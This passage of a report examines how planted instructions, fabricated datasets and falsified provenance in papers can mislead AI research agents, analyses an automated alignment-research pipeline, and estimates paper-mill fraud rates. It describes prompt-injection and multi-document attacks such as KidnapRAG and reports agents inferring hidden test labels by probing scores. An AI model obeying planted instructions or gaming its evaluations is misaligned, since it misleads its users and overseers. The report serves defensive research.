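# How false and manipulated scientific papers can mislead AI research agents, and how to guard against it

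## How research agents use papers, and who can tamper with them

A research agent is an AI system that searches for sources, plans, runs analyses or experiments, and writes up the results with little human help. OpenAI and Google have each released one under the name Deep Research, and Anthropic has used its own agents, called automated alignment researchers, to work on making AI models behave as intended. An agent can open hundreds of web pages in a few minutes to an hour, and the user will never look at most of them. In technical fields, many of those pages are preprints, which are papers posted before peer review or without it.

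Whoever writes the pages an agent reads has some influence over what it concludes, which is normally the purpose of reading. But someone can also make or alter a paper, dataset or web page to lead the agent to a particular false conclusion. Such a document is called a poisoned source.

### One question, four stages

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 34 studies of attacks on these agents and defences against those attacks. It divides an agent's work into four stages: retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report generation. An agent might go through these stages when a researcher asks it which training methods make a language model less likely to flatter its users.

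The agent first sends queries to a search engine or a paper index, gets back a list and fetches some of the items on it. The fetched text goes straight into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next words. At this stage an outsider can affect which pages turn up and what is on them. The search company decides the ranking and the publisher decides the content, while the user controls neither. One question may involve tens or hundreds of searches, and the agent rewords its queries as it goes, so an attacker cannot know the queries in advance but gets many chances to match one. A website can also recognise an agent's visit and show it a different page from the one a person sees, so anyone checking the citation afterwards would not see what the agent read. None of the 34 studies examines this trick specifically. Authors cannot use it on a preprint server, because the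 server delivers the file.

In planning, the agent splits the question into smaller ones and decides what to do next from what it has already read. If the first paper it opens measures flattery with a new test, the agent may search for that test, rank every method by it and, if it runs experiments, use it there too. A paper can therefore change what the agent investigates without giving it any instructions. Luo and colleagues describe an attack, KidnapRAG, that does this deliberately with three kinds of document. One attracts the first search, another leads the agent to reword its query, and the last supplies the false evidence. The last document can be unrelated to the user's original question, as long as one of the agent's queries can retrieve it. Only nine of the 34 studies deal with planning at all, so Luo and colleagues ran their own experiment on it.

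The agent then decides what to believe by removing duplicates, judging which sources are credible and settling conflicts between them. Most systems leave these judgements to the model's own sense of authority, consistency and date. Outside text can sway the model by looking authoritative or by agreeing with other outside text. If four papers report that a method halves flattery and one reports no effect, the agent will probably believe the four, even if one person wrote them all. Luo and colleagues review an evaluation in which ten search agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when the false pages supported each other. In another study, even true but distracting material lowered search agents' accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average.

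Finally, the agent writes its report, with citations. A false claim that has survived to this stage appears among dozens of sound ones, with its own reference. Checking that reference will confirm that the source makes the claim, but not that the claim is true. If the user puts the report online, other agents can find and cite it.

### Text to study and text to obey

A sensible reader who finds a command in the middle of a paper ignores it, and older kinds of software can do the same. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the comparison with databases. An attacker could once type a database command into the name field of a web form and have the database run it. Programmers fixed this by passing the program's own command separately from the contents of the field, so that the database engine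 never treats the contents as a command.

The developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched paper reach a language model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model processes all of it in the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers label parts of the sequence, for example as the user's message or a tool's output, and train models to give some labels priority over others. But the labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and training produces only a tendency to respect them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) finds that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from its label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats labels and written warnings as good engineering practice that creates no hard boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic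 AI* (2026) similarly holds that training models to prioritize some labels lowers the risk but does not remove it.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested which instructions models follow when instructions conflict. It gave 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) tasks with up to five instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as five different ways of capitalising the field names in an output. The instructions came from the system's operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the same lines came in separate messages, that share fell to 23 to 63%. When an operator's policy at the start conflicted with a later line from the user, a tool or a note, every Qwen model followed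 the later line in most cases. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models mostly kept to the policy when they took any action. By a keyword count, under 3% of the replies to a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict.

These conflicts were harmless disagreements about formats and file locations, and the largest model had 122 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a frontier agent would obey a malicious paper. They still make it doubtful that ranking documents below other sources of instructions is enough to stop an agent from obeying them. The models also rarely mentioned the conflicts, which is more troubling for anyone running a pipeline because a user who reads only the final answer would seldom learn of them.

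### Three ways to tamper

The missing boundary lets attackers use planted instructions, which are text placed in a document to make an AI that reads it do what the attacker wants. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The technique has appeared in scientific papers since at least 2025, when readers found preprints containing hidden requests for praise from AI reviewers.

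Fabricated content can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) made false versions of real public datasets, including one on accidents involving self-driving and human-driven cars in California. They added invented entries, built in misleading relationships between variables and wrote a matching description, then uploaded the result to a repository where an agent could find it. An agent that analyses such a file does what its user asked and calculates correctly, but uses false data.

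The third attack gives readers false reasons to trust a paper, rather than altering its content. It falsifies the paper's provenance, the record of where a claim or dataset came from and who handled it. Steinn Sigurðsson, the scientific director of the preprint server arXiv, told CERN Courier (2026) of several cases in which people had posted papers under the name of a scientific collaboration without permission. Some were members who had skipped the internal clearance, and others had no connection with the collaboration and had added it as an author without telling it.

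An attacker can combine all three in one document, but each needs a different defence. A filter that looks for commands won't detect false data in a table, and a check that the authors exist won't catch a real researcher who invents results.

Unlike the attacks above, poisoning a model's training data changes the model itself, so the damage carries into every later use. Those attacks work through material the model retrieves during a task, so a user who discovers the bad source can discard it and redo any work that relied on it.

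### What servers and data platforms check

arXiv is the main preprint server for computer science, and so for most AI research. It moderates papers before posting them, which is easy to mistake for review. Its page *Volunteer Moderators* describes "quick checks" on whether a paper is in the right subject area and likely to interest professional researchers. If a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up. A typical day may mean ten papers in about ten minutes. arXiv can decline a paper for falsified content, but a moderator with a minute to spend will notice only the crudest kind.

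arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024, and the 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years (Avasthi, 2026).

arXiv has answered with a series of new rules:

- Since 21 January 2026 a first-time author has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Before that, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, called the change an attempt to clamp down on fraudulent submissions.
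- Review articles and position papers in computer science now need proof that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, The Decoder reports.
- Authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper, such as references to works that do not exist, risk a one-year suspension. arXiv looks for such papers with a detection algorithm and also takes complaints from readers.
- Since 1 October 2026 each author may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count, as Avasthi points out in a post critical of the limit. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

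These rules should help against a flood of careless papers, though research-integrity experts warn in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that the suspension rule may be impossible to police at scale. The rules do less against someone who deliberately submits a false paper. A limit of two papers a month doesn't hinder a forger who needs only one, and the suspension rule catches people who did not read their own reference list, which a competent forger will have done. Endorsement is probably the most serious obstacle, because it requires the cooperation of someone with a record in the field, but endorsers vouch that a paper belongs in that field, and arXiv does not ask them to verify the work.

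Other servers work in a similar way. SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, has a moderator look at every paper before it appears, and its *Moderation Policy* extends this to new versions of accepted papers. If moderators checked only the first version, an author could evade the check by submitting a harmless paper and later replacing it with a different one.

Publishing a dataset is even easier. Anyone with a free account can post one on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle or the Open Science Framework without an endorser or a moderator's review. Gyevnár and colleagues call GitHub and the Open Science Framework "loosely moderated" and say that scientists trust them anyway. They used all four platforms in their experiment, but kept the false data from the public by storing it in private repositories that they made look public to the agents. Their results therefore show what agents do with a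 poisoned dataset, but not how soon a platform or its users would notice one.

### Who can do what

Luo and colleagues sort attackers into levels by what they can do. Level zero has no attacker, because an agent that cites a non-existent paper does the same harm as one that somebody has misled. The last column of the table applies the levels to someone with an account on a preprint server and no other special access.

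| Level | What the attacker can do | Example | Open to an ordinary preprint author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; there is no attacker | The agent invents a reference | Does not apply |
| C1 | Publish pages of their own | A website built to rank well in searches | Yes: a preprint or a dataset |
| C2 | Edit pages that belong to others and that agents already read | A forum comment or wiki edit | Yes, on sites that accept public edits |
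| C3 | Place entries in the search results | An advertisement, a compromised search tool | Only by paying for a slot or breaking in |
| C4 | Give the agent its task | A user who presents a harmful request as research | No |
| C5 | Watch the agent's queries or traffic | A search provider | No |
| C6 | Control a supplier of the agent | A crawling service or tool server | No |

Luo and colleagues rank the levels from weakest to strongest. This order works up to C3, but C4 and C5 look more like different kinds of access than greater powers, and someone who only watches queries cannot change a conclusion.

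Of the 34 studies, 23 assume C1, three consider C2, two C3 and none C6. Most of the research therefore covers the access a preprint author has, although attacks may work better at other levels. In a C2 study that Luo and colleagues review, after an edit of about 13 words to a single popular discussion page, three open-source agents retrieved the altered page in 57 to 76% of runs and cited it in 38 to 51% of their reports. In a C3 study, which put one unreliable website into real search results, the most vulnerable set-up failed 90.5% of the time. The two studies measure different things, so their results can't be used to rank the levels. But C2 is attractive to an attacker because the page already ranks well and has readers' trust.

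A preprint has some of that attraction too. It is technically C1, the author's own text on its own page, but it sits alongside the work of honest scientists on a domain that research agents have good reason to read. A filter against new or obscure websites, one of the simpler defences against C1, would let it through. The preprint's author may also be better than most attackers at predicting what the agent will search for. Luo and colleagues assume that a realistic attacker does not know the user's queries, but in a small field whose researchers publish their open problems, a well-read outsider could guess a fair number of those queries.

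## Finding where the literature can change an alignment pipeline's results

Anthropic has published two systems in which agents do alignment research by themselves, both described in enough detail to trace where a false paper could enter the research and what it could change. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the later system, from August 2026. The study is also on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The system's automated alignment researchers (AARs) looked for ways to train small open-weight models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obedience to planted instructions.

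Neither study tested how its agents respond to a false paper. The effects of a poisoned source described below are inferred from the studies' reports of how the agents worked.

### From search to score

Each run targets one kind of bad behaviour and starts with a literature review. Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Chen and colleagues call librarians, search the web in parallel. One covers safety training in general, one covers methods and benchmarks for the behaviour, one covers its causes and measurement, and one covers recent work in neighbouring areas. For each method it finds, a librarian adds an entry to a shared survey. The entry is a short guide to reproducing the method, with its main idea, when it should help, its training objective and a list of steps with settings.

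Five AARs, running the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round an AAR starts a fresh session, reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web again and ranks a few candidate methods. It describes its choice in a "mini-paper" that cites at least five works and contains no results. One monitor reads the code and rejects any method that trains on benchmark data or on text from a stronger model. Another compares the code with the mini-paper. If both approve, the AAR trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sends it to a separate evaluator. The score and the code go to a forum that all five AARs read.

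The evaluator runs three to five benchmarks and works out, for each, how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The total is the geometric mean of these fractions, so it is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. Another benchmark, which the AARs never see, tests whether the gain carries over to new material. Chen and colleagues also audit the best methods with Petri, a tool in which another model generates conversations meant to bring out the bad behaviour.

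The librarians choose the sources. In the appendix on the literature review, Chen and colleagues give the four subject areas and the format of an entry, but report no check of sources' credibility. They mention no rule about peer review, authorship or replication, no search for retractions and no filter for planted instructions. The one entry they print, in shortened form, rates its method's relevance as "high" and cites two preprints and a piece by the company Thinking Machines Lab, but has no field for how far to trust them. The two monitors are meant to compare the code with the rules and with the mini-paper, and neither is assigned to open the cited works.

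Human contributors to the same study faced a stricter check. For comparison with the agents, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas, and a second expert reviewed each one, partly for its grounding in the work it cited. Chen and colleagues report no such review of the agents' 1,601 mini-papers. They print the best human idea on deception next to the best AAR method, and both cite a preprint with the same identifier. The human lists it as "Bias-augmented consistency training", by Chua and others, 2024, while the AAR lists it as "Behavioural Consistency Training", by Chua and Evans, 2025. The identifier dates from March 2024, which fits the human's version. The AAR's error did no damage, since the method was tested in training anyway, but it got through every check in the harness and into a winning mini-paper.

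All this makes the shared survey a single point of failure. If one librarian accepts a false preprint once, its claim becomes a survey entry that looks like the entries for sound papers. Five agents then read that entry at the start of every session, in a run that tries about 150 methods. Fresh sessions normally limit the damage from a bad document because the agent's context starts empty each time, but they don't help when agents reread the claim in every session. The librarians also check the survey for duplicates before adding to it, which saves work but gives a second librarian who finds the same method a reason to move on without forming its own view. AARs can also add entries during a run, so a source that the librarians missed or ignored may still get in later.

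### How much the agents depend on what they read

On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach Chen and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and others. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. If they are right, anyone who passed off a false paper as the standard work on a subject would determine most of what the agents try.

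The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents may have settled on the technique for its high score, copied each other through the forum, or known it from their training. The earlier Anthropic study is a useful comparison because its agents had no literature review. In that study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (spring 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They scored each method by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and the same strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

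Those agents had code for training models, Wen and colleagues' versions of earlier methods, a forum and an evaluation service. Wen and colleagues list no tool for searching the literature, so papers probably influenced the work mainly through the people who picked the baselines and datasets, and through what the model remembered. Agents without an assigned direction still soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, and assigning each agent a different direction prevented this. Agents can evidently converge without a shared survey, and we don't know how much of the convergence in the August study came from reading.

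Chen and colleagues come closer to an answer by rerunning the search for sycophancy methods with parts of the harness removed and comparing the best result after 150 scored methods.

| What the agents had | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| Everything except the forum | 17.1% |
| A literature review prepared beforehand, no internet | 29.4% |
| No literature review and no internet | 20.7% |

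With the internet switched off in both cases, agents with a literature review scored nearly nine percentage points higher than agents without one. Among agents with a review, losing internet access didn't detectably lower the score. But each figure comes from one run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a set-up, the results differed by more than the gaps in the table, so the experiment doesn't establish that the review helps. It does suggest that agents can achieve most of the full system's performance without any reading, since they scored 20.7% and the full system scored 23.3%.

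The 29.4% figure is the one most worth retesting for anyone worried about poisoned sources. If agents work as well from a review prepared in advance as from the live web, their operators could inspect the review before the run and keep it fixed. The review could still include a poisoned paper, but nobody could add one during the run.

Some evidence also suggests that the agents drop ideas that score badly, whatever their source. In a test on jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model into harmful answers), Chen and colleagues gave five AARs five different human ideas to start from. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and over seven runs the teams with human ideas did no better than those without. On jailbreaks and on concealed uncertainty, AARs also switched from one standard training method to another partway through, once the second proved better. What an agent reads seems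 to have limited influence on it as long as the experiments can contradict what it read.

### Which false claims an experiment exposes

Not every false claim meets such an experiment. The table sets out what would probably happen to different kinds in the August harness.

| False claim or source | Would the benchmark scores expose it? |
|---|---|
| A useless method works | Yes, after one failed attempt |
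| A method is safe, when it does harm outside the tests | No |
| A good method fails | No, if the agents believe it and never try the method |
| A flawed benchmark measures the behaviour well | Rarely, since the benchmark helps to produce the score |
| A wrong explanation of why a method works | No, if the method works anyway |
| A public dataset is sound training material | Only if it changes behaviour that the benchmarks test |

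Suppose a preprint reports that a new training method halves sycophancy when it actually does nothing. An AAR implements the method, trains for half an hour, gets a poor score and tries something else. This uses up one of about 150 attempts, and running the AAR costs roughly $4 an hour for the model, plus the GPU. The harness routinely tests claims of this sort by trying to replicate them. An agent that only reads and summarises papers has no comparable protection.

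A method that works on the benchmarks but does damage elsewhere is harder to catch. The harness rejects methods that harm general ability, but it tests only general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, with samples so small that a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points gets through. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say that this check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. Someone who wanted agents to adopt a harmful recipe would therefore want one that succeeds on the public safety benchmarks, because the agents' own tests would confirm that success.

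A false report that a good method fails can stop an agent from ever testing that method. The researcher behind the best human idea on deception avoided preference optimisation because published studies had found that it could backfire on small datasets. In one of them, a model's rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. There is no reason to doubt that finding, and taking it seriously was good practice. But if it had been false, the scores would not have revealed the mistake, because the researcher had no result from the rejected method for comparison. Agents cannot simply ignore negative results, however, because these save them a great deal of wasted work.

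Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests how much a false paper could harm results. They forbade certain techniques on sycophancy and let the AARs search for the best alternative. Without restrictions, the agents closed 26.4% of the gap. When they could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, they closed 4.5%, although they proposed more methods than in any other run. Allowing one form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own outputs under better conditions, raised this to 18.7%. A false paper that persuaded every agent to avoid the forbidden techniques could do similar damage. These figures again come from single runs, and they are best read as a worst case because an agent can doubt a paper and try the technique anyway, whereas the AARs could not get round the ban.

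Two extra runs used a variation on the harness in which a judge with web search rejected any proposal it found too close to existing work. A preprint claiming to have already used a good method could therefore also get that method rejected, even if the preprint's experiments never took place. The AAR could resubmit without limit, so the main harm would be lost time.

Benchmarks also come from the literature, but people do check them. Chen and colleagues looked at roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark. They asked whether the labels were correct, whether the benchmark differed from others in the set, whether it brought out the behaviour and whether it ran quickly enough. In a benchmark of 200 examples, the average size in the study, a random sample of 25 would miss ten wrong labels about one time in four, but ten wrong labels would not change the score much.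 A benchmark that consistently rewards the wrong thing would be much worse, because the total is a geometric mean. If a method really reduced sycophancy but left that benchmark's score unchanged, its total would be zero, and the leaderboard would favour methods that happened to improve the score on the bad benchmark as well as the good ones.

Even benchmarks made in good faith can reward the wrong thing. When Chen and colleagues had AARs optimise for one jailbreak benchmark at a time, two well-known benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, gave the highest scores to models that also refused harmless requests. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed a separate check for this problem closed 95.2% of the gap, against 43.1% for methods that passed. The check worked because the researchers already knew about the problem. In a similar test on planted instructions, a method closed 70.9% of the gap on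 the one benchmark it was optimised for, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. Using several benchmarks from different authors therefore defends against both honest and deliberate flaws. The Petri audit adds some protection because its conversations are new, but the auditor's instructions target the same behaviour that the benchmarks measure, so a mistaken definition of sycophancy would carry over into the audit.

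An experiment can succeed even when the explanation given for it is false. The AAR's winning method on deception retrains only a model's attention layers, which move information between words, and not its other main layers. The mini-paper justifies this by citing a 2021 paper that located factual recall in those other layers. The method closed 82% of the gap, which is good evidence for the method as a whole but very little evidence for the claim about recall. If the claim were false, the method might still work, and the next agent to read the mini-paper would see a result that apparently confirmed the claim.

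An agent in this harness can retrieve a public dataset and train the target model on it, so a poisoned source can become poisoned training data. Of the 1,601 proposed methods, 88% used public datasets. The evaluator would detect data that made the model more sycophantic in ordinary conversations, but would probably miss data that changed its behaviour only in response to a rare phrase. The risk extends beyond small models, since in a further experiment Claude Sonnet 5 used this approach to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The winning training set had about 2,400 examples, from simple templates and public datasets. A person could read them all in a few days, but most training sets are too large for that.

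### Questions that no benchmark can settle

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (2026), argues that the most important parts of alignment research are those where nobody can reliably tell whether an answer is right. An automated programme would eventually have to estimate how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Researchers can't find out by deploying a dangerous model and waiting. They have to judge how much they can learn about that model from an honesty test or an experiment on a weaker one, and then combine many such results.

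Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning that they have no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. An agent trained on human approval will tend to make the errors that human reviewers miss. In most sciences later work corrects such errors, but here the correction may come only after someone has relied on a mistaken safety assessment and released a misaligned model.

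Combining results can lead to a wrong conclusion even if each result is sound within its stated limits. In an example by Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each give evidence that a model is not scheming. Scheming looks unlikely if the papers are treated as independent. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, the evidence from all of them can fail at once.

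Bowkis and colleagues deliberately exclude sabotage by the agents from their argument, and they don't discuss poisoned literature. But their example suggests that an outsider could gain the most from a single false paper if a librarian wrote its false assumption into the shared survey. Studies that build on that assumption would tend to agree with each other, and a reviewer might take the agreement as a reason for confidence. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to eventually invent their own measures of alignment, which would give a false assumption another way to spread.

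Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that their own tasks are comparatively safe to automate. On the blog they write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the preprint they say only that benchmarks set in advance replace open-ended human judgement. The later wording is better, since people chose those benchmarks and judged them partly on 25 examples. Wen and colleagues likewise want to hand measurable problems to agents first, so that human researchers have time for the vaguer ones. They hope a general solution to supervising strong models with weak ones would then help with problems nobody can grade, and they expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck.

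Starting with measurable tasks guards well against false claims that a method works, but less well against flaws in the evaluation itself. In the spring study, agents worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, which none of the researchers had predicted. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. The August harness prevents agents from working out the labels this way by never letting them see the test examples or submit answers to them, but it still relies on people to choose sound benchmarks.

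Someone with limited time to check an AAR's sources can therefore rely on experiments to test most claims about promising methods. Their time is better spent on the papers behind the benchmarks, and on any negative result or shared assumption that has kept the agents from trying something. They could also run a few of the methods that agents dismissed because of a single paper, since each run would take only half an hour of GPU time.

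## Estimating how much fraudulent research is in circulation

How carefully an agent should check a source depends partly on how often sources are fake. A reasonable starting estimate is that 2% of published machine learning papers are fake, though the evidence is consistent with anything from a fraction of 1% to about 7%. Biomedicine has better data, which put the average near 3% and parts of cancer research well above that. No usable figure exists for preprints. Most of these figures measure the output of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers, authorships or citations, so they are a poor guide to fraud intended to change what readers believe.

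### How a paper mill works

A mill makes money by producing papers quickly. According to Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, writers probably start from templates with ready-made sentences, swap in a different technical term each time, and reuse or alter old images. The mill then sells places in the list of authors. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026), in *BuyTheBy*, collected 18,710 advertisements from seven such businesses in seven countries. The median price was $788 for first author and $420 for fifth, and the most expensive place cost $5,631. Some sellers name the journal. Others promise only that the journal will be listed in a database such as Scopus, which matters to buyers whose employers give credit only for listed journals.

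One seller noticed that researchers were monitoring its website and added 17,763 fake contracts, with titles adapted from real published articles. The researchers recognised the fakes because their purchase buttons did not work and their prices were all zero. More convincing fakes might have ended up in the dataset.

Some papers also get help from journal editors. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked up who had edited each paper in PLOS ONE. They identified 45 suspicious editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of those it later retracted. The journal had also retracted papers written by 25 of these editors. One group of these editors, active from 2020 to 2023, sent most of their own submissions to each other. Richardson and colleagues can't tell whether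 this was the work of a commercial paper mill or an informal circle exchanging favours.

Anyone with such contacts can publish in batches. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 papers that shared images with one another. The papers in each cluster had mostly appeared around the same time and with the same few publishers, as one would expect if a mill drew on one stock of images and placed the results together. When a journal becomes unusable, the business can move to another. A company called ARDA listed 14 journals on its website in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. Scopus later dropped a third of the ARDA journals it had covered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered. ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its website and added new ones. The journals it lists have published many papers far outside their subjects, including one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal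 on HIV care.

### Suspected, proven and retracted papers

A paper is suspected of being fraudulent when it has features that experts associate with paper mills, such as an image that also appears in an unrelated study. Proving fraud requires stronger evidence, such as an investigation that finds the experiment never took place. Journals decide whether to retract a paper, and they can retract one over an honest mistake or may leave a fake one in place for years.

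Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 32,786 suspected paper-mill papers from expert collections. They found 29,956 of these in a public index, and journals had retracted 28.7% of those. Abalkina and Kleiner, in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, cite an estimate of 400,000 mill papers, of which journals have retracted or corrected 56,000, or 14%. If these figures are roughly right, the real number of mill papers is between three and seven times the number of retractions.

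The number of suspected papers doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and all papers every 15. If those rates continued, the suspected share of the literature would double about every 20 months. Richardson and colleagues warn that part of the trend may come from people looking harder for fraud, and that large-scale fraud may have existed long before anyone noticed it.

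Scancar and colleagues avoided some of this problem by applying one test to a whole literature. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as mill products and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The model then screened 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 and flagged 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Publishers may have started to keep more mill papers out, or PubMed, the database used, may not yet have listed all the recent papers. Mills may also have switched to AI-written text that the model doesn't recognise, in which case the fall would only reflect a less sensitive test.

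A flag does not prove fraud, and the model's errors can be used to correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In its first test, the model caught 87% of mill papers and wrongly flagged 4.4% of genuine ones, which gives an estimated true share of 6.7%. In a second test, on mill papers that image experts had collected, it again caught 87% but wrongly flagged only 0.9%, which gives 10.4%. Both estimates depend on the choice of genuine papers, which Scancar and colleagues took mainly from four leading journals and from countries with few or no known mill retractions. These papers may have been unusually easy to tell apart from mill papers. If the model wrongly flags nearly 10% of ordinary papers, false alarms could account for every flag. That is unlikely, because the model also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers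 had found faulty DNA sequences or cell lines. But the false alarm rate for ordinary papers is still uncertain, so 7 to 10% is a rough range at best.

Other estimates are lower. Scancar and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 3% for biology and medicine as a whole. Publishers believe about 2% of submissions to most journals are fake, although some report up to one in seven, according to The Conversation's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*. An older study cited by Richardson and colleagues found improperly duplicated images in 3.8% of more than 20,000 papers, and the duplication looked deliberate in at least half of those cases. This suggests a rate of about 2% or more, including cheating done without a paper mill.

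Fraud is much more common in some subjects than in others, even when the subjects are closely related. Scancar and colleagues' model flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer but under 2% of those on cancer epidemiology. Richardson and colleagues compared six areas of RNA biology and found retraction rates of about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 and up to about 4% for work on microRNAs and cancer. Journals published corrections at similar rates in all six, so closer scrutiny of some areas probably doesn't explain the difference.

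### Machine learning and preprints

No study has measured the overall rate of fraud in machine learning. The closest is *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026). It sampled 101 papers at random from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023 that used machine learning to predict where programs have bugs. Two of the 101 (2%) contained "tortured phrases", strange substitutes for standard terms that can result when someone runs copied text through rewording software. One of them called bugs "software insects". With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 2% figure runs from 0.2 to 7%.

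Tortured phrases are only one sign of a paper mill, and a competent mill avoids them. An author who reworded a copied passage may still have done the experiment honestly. The 2% figure is nevertheless a reasonable starting point because it fits the estimates for submissions and for biomedicine. The same audit found 427 problems of design and reporting, and only one paper had none. An agent reading this literature would therefore encounter weak experiments far more often than fake ones.

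Advertisements give another partial count. Pirelli (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, compared over 4,000 titles and topics offered for sale on social media with papers from conferences of the IEEE, an engineering society that publishes a large part of computer science. The comparison found 2,062 matching papers in 366 conference proceedings, including 23.5% of the papers at one conference. The advertisements date from 2021 to 2025, and some author places cost as little as $64, according to Brainard (2026), in *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published*. Since 2003 the IEEE has published over 100,000 conference papers a year on average, so 2,062 in five years is about 0.4%. This is a minimum, because it leaves out papers that mills sold privately or renamed before publication. The IEEE has retracted 66 of the 2,062 papers, or 3%.

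Retractions are even less informative about fraud in computer science than in other fields. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a count by Shepperd and Yousefi in which computer science papers make up 8% of the Retraction Watch database, the main public list of retractions. Of those papers, 56% were retracted with little or no explanation, compared with 26% in other disciplines, so nobody can tell from the notices how many were fraudulent.

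For preprint servers, the only evidence is about volume. Contaldi (2026) found that since December 2025, arXiv submissions outside computer science have run 17% above their earlier trend, and that mathematics submissions doubled in the year to September 2026. The AI category was already growing by 47% a year and shows no extra jump. Contaldi chose not to try to detect AI-written text or fraud, and the additional papers may be mostly honest.

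Paper mills have little reason to use preprint servers, since their customers want papers in journals that count towards a career. Almost two-thirds of the advertisements in BuyTheBy mention Scopus. The share of mill papers may therefore be lower on arXiv than in journals. But arXiv lets people publish for free without peer review, which suits someone who cares more about being read than about career credit.

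| Literature | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | Estimated mill papers | 3% |
| Cancer research, 1999–2024 | Titles and abstracts resembling retracted mill papers | 9.9% flagged, perhaps 7–10% after correction |
| IEEE conferences, about 2021–2025 | Papers that had appeared in public advertisements | At least about 0.4% |
| Machine learning for software defects, 2019–2023 | Papers with tortured phrases | 2% (0.2–7%) |
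| Preprint servers | No measurement of fraud | Unknown |

Fabricated citations are easier to count. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports them in one in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in early 2026. However, careless use of AI can produce fabricated citations without any intent to deceive.

### Career credit, money and doubt

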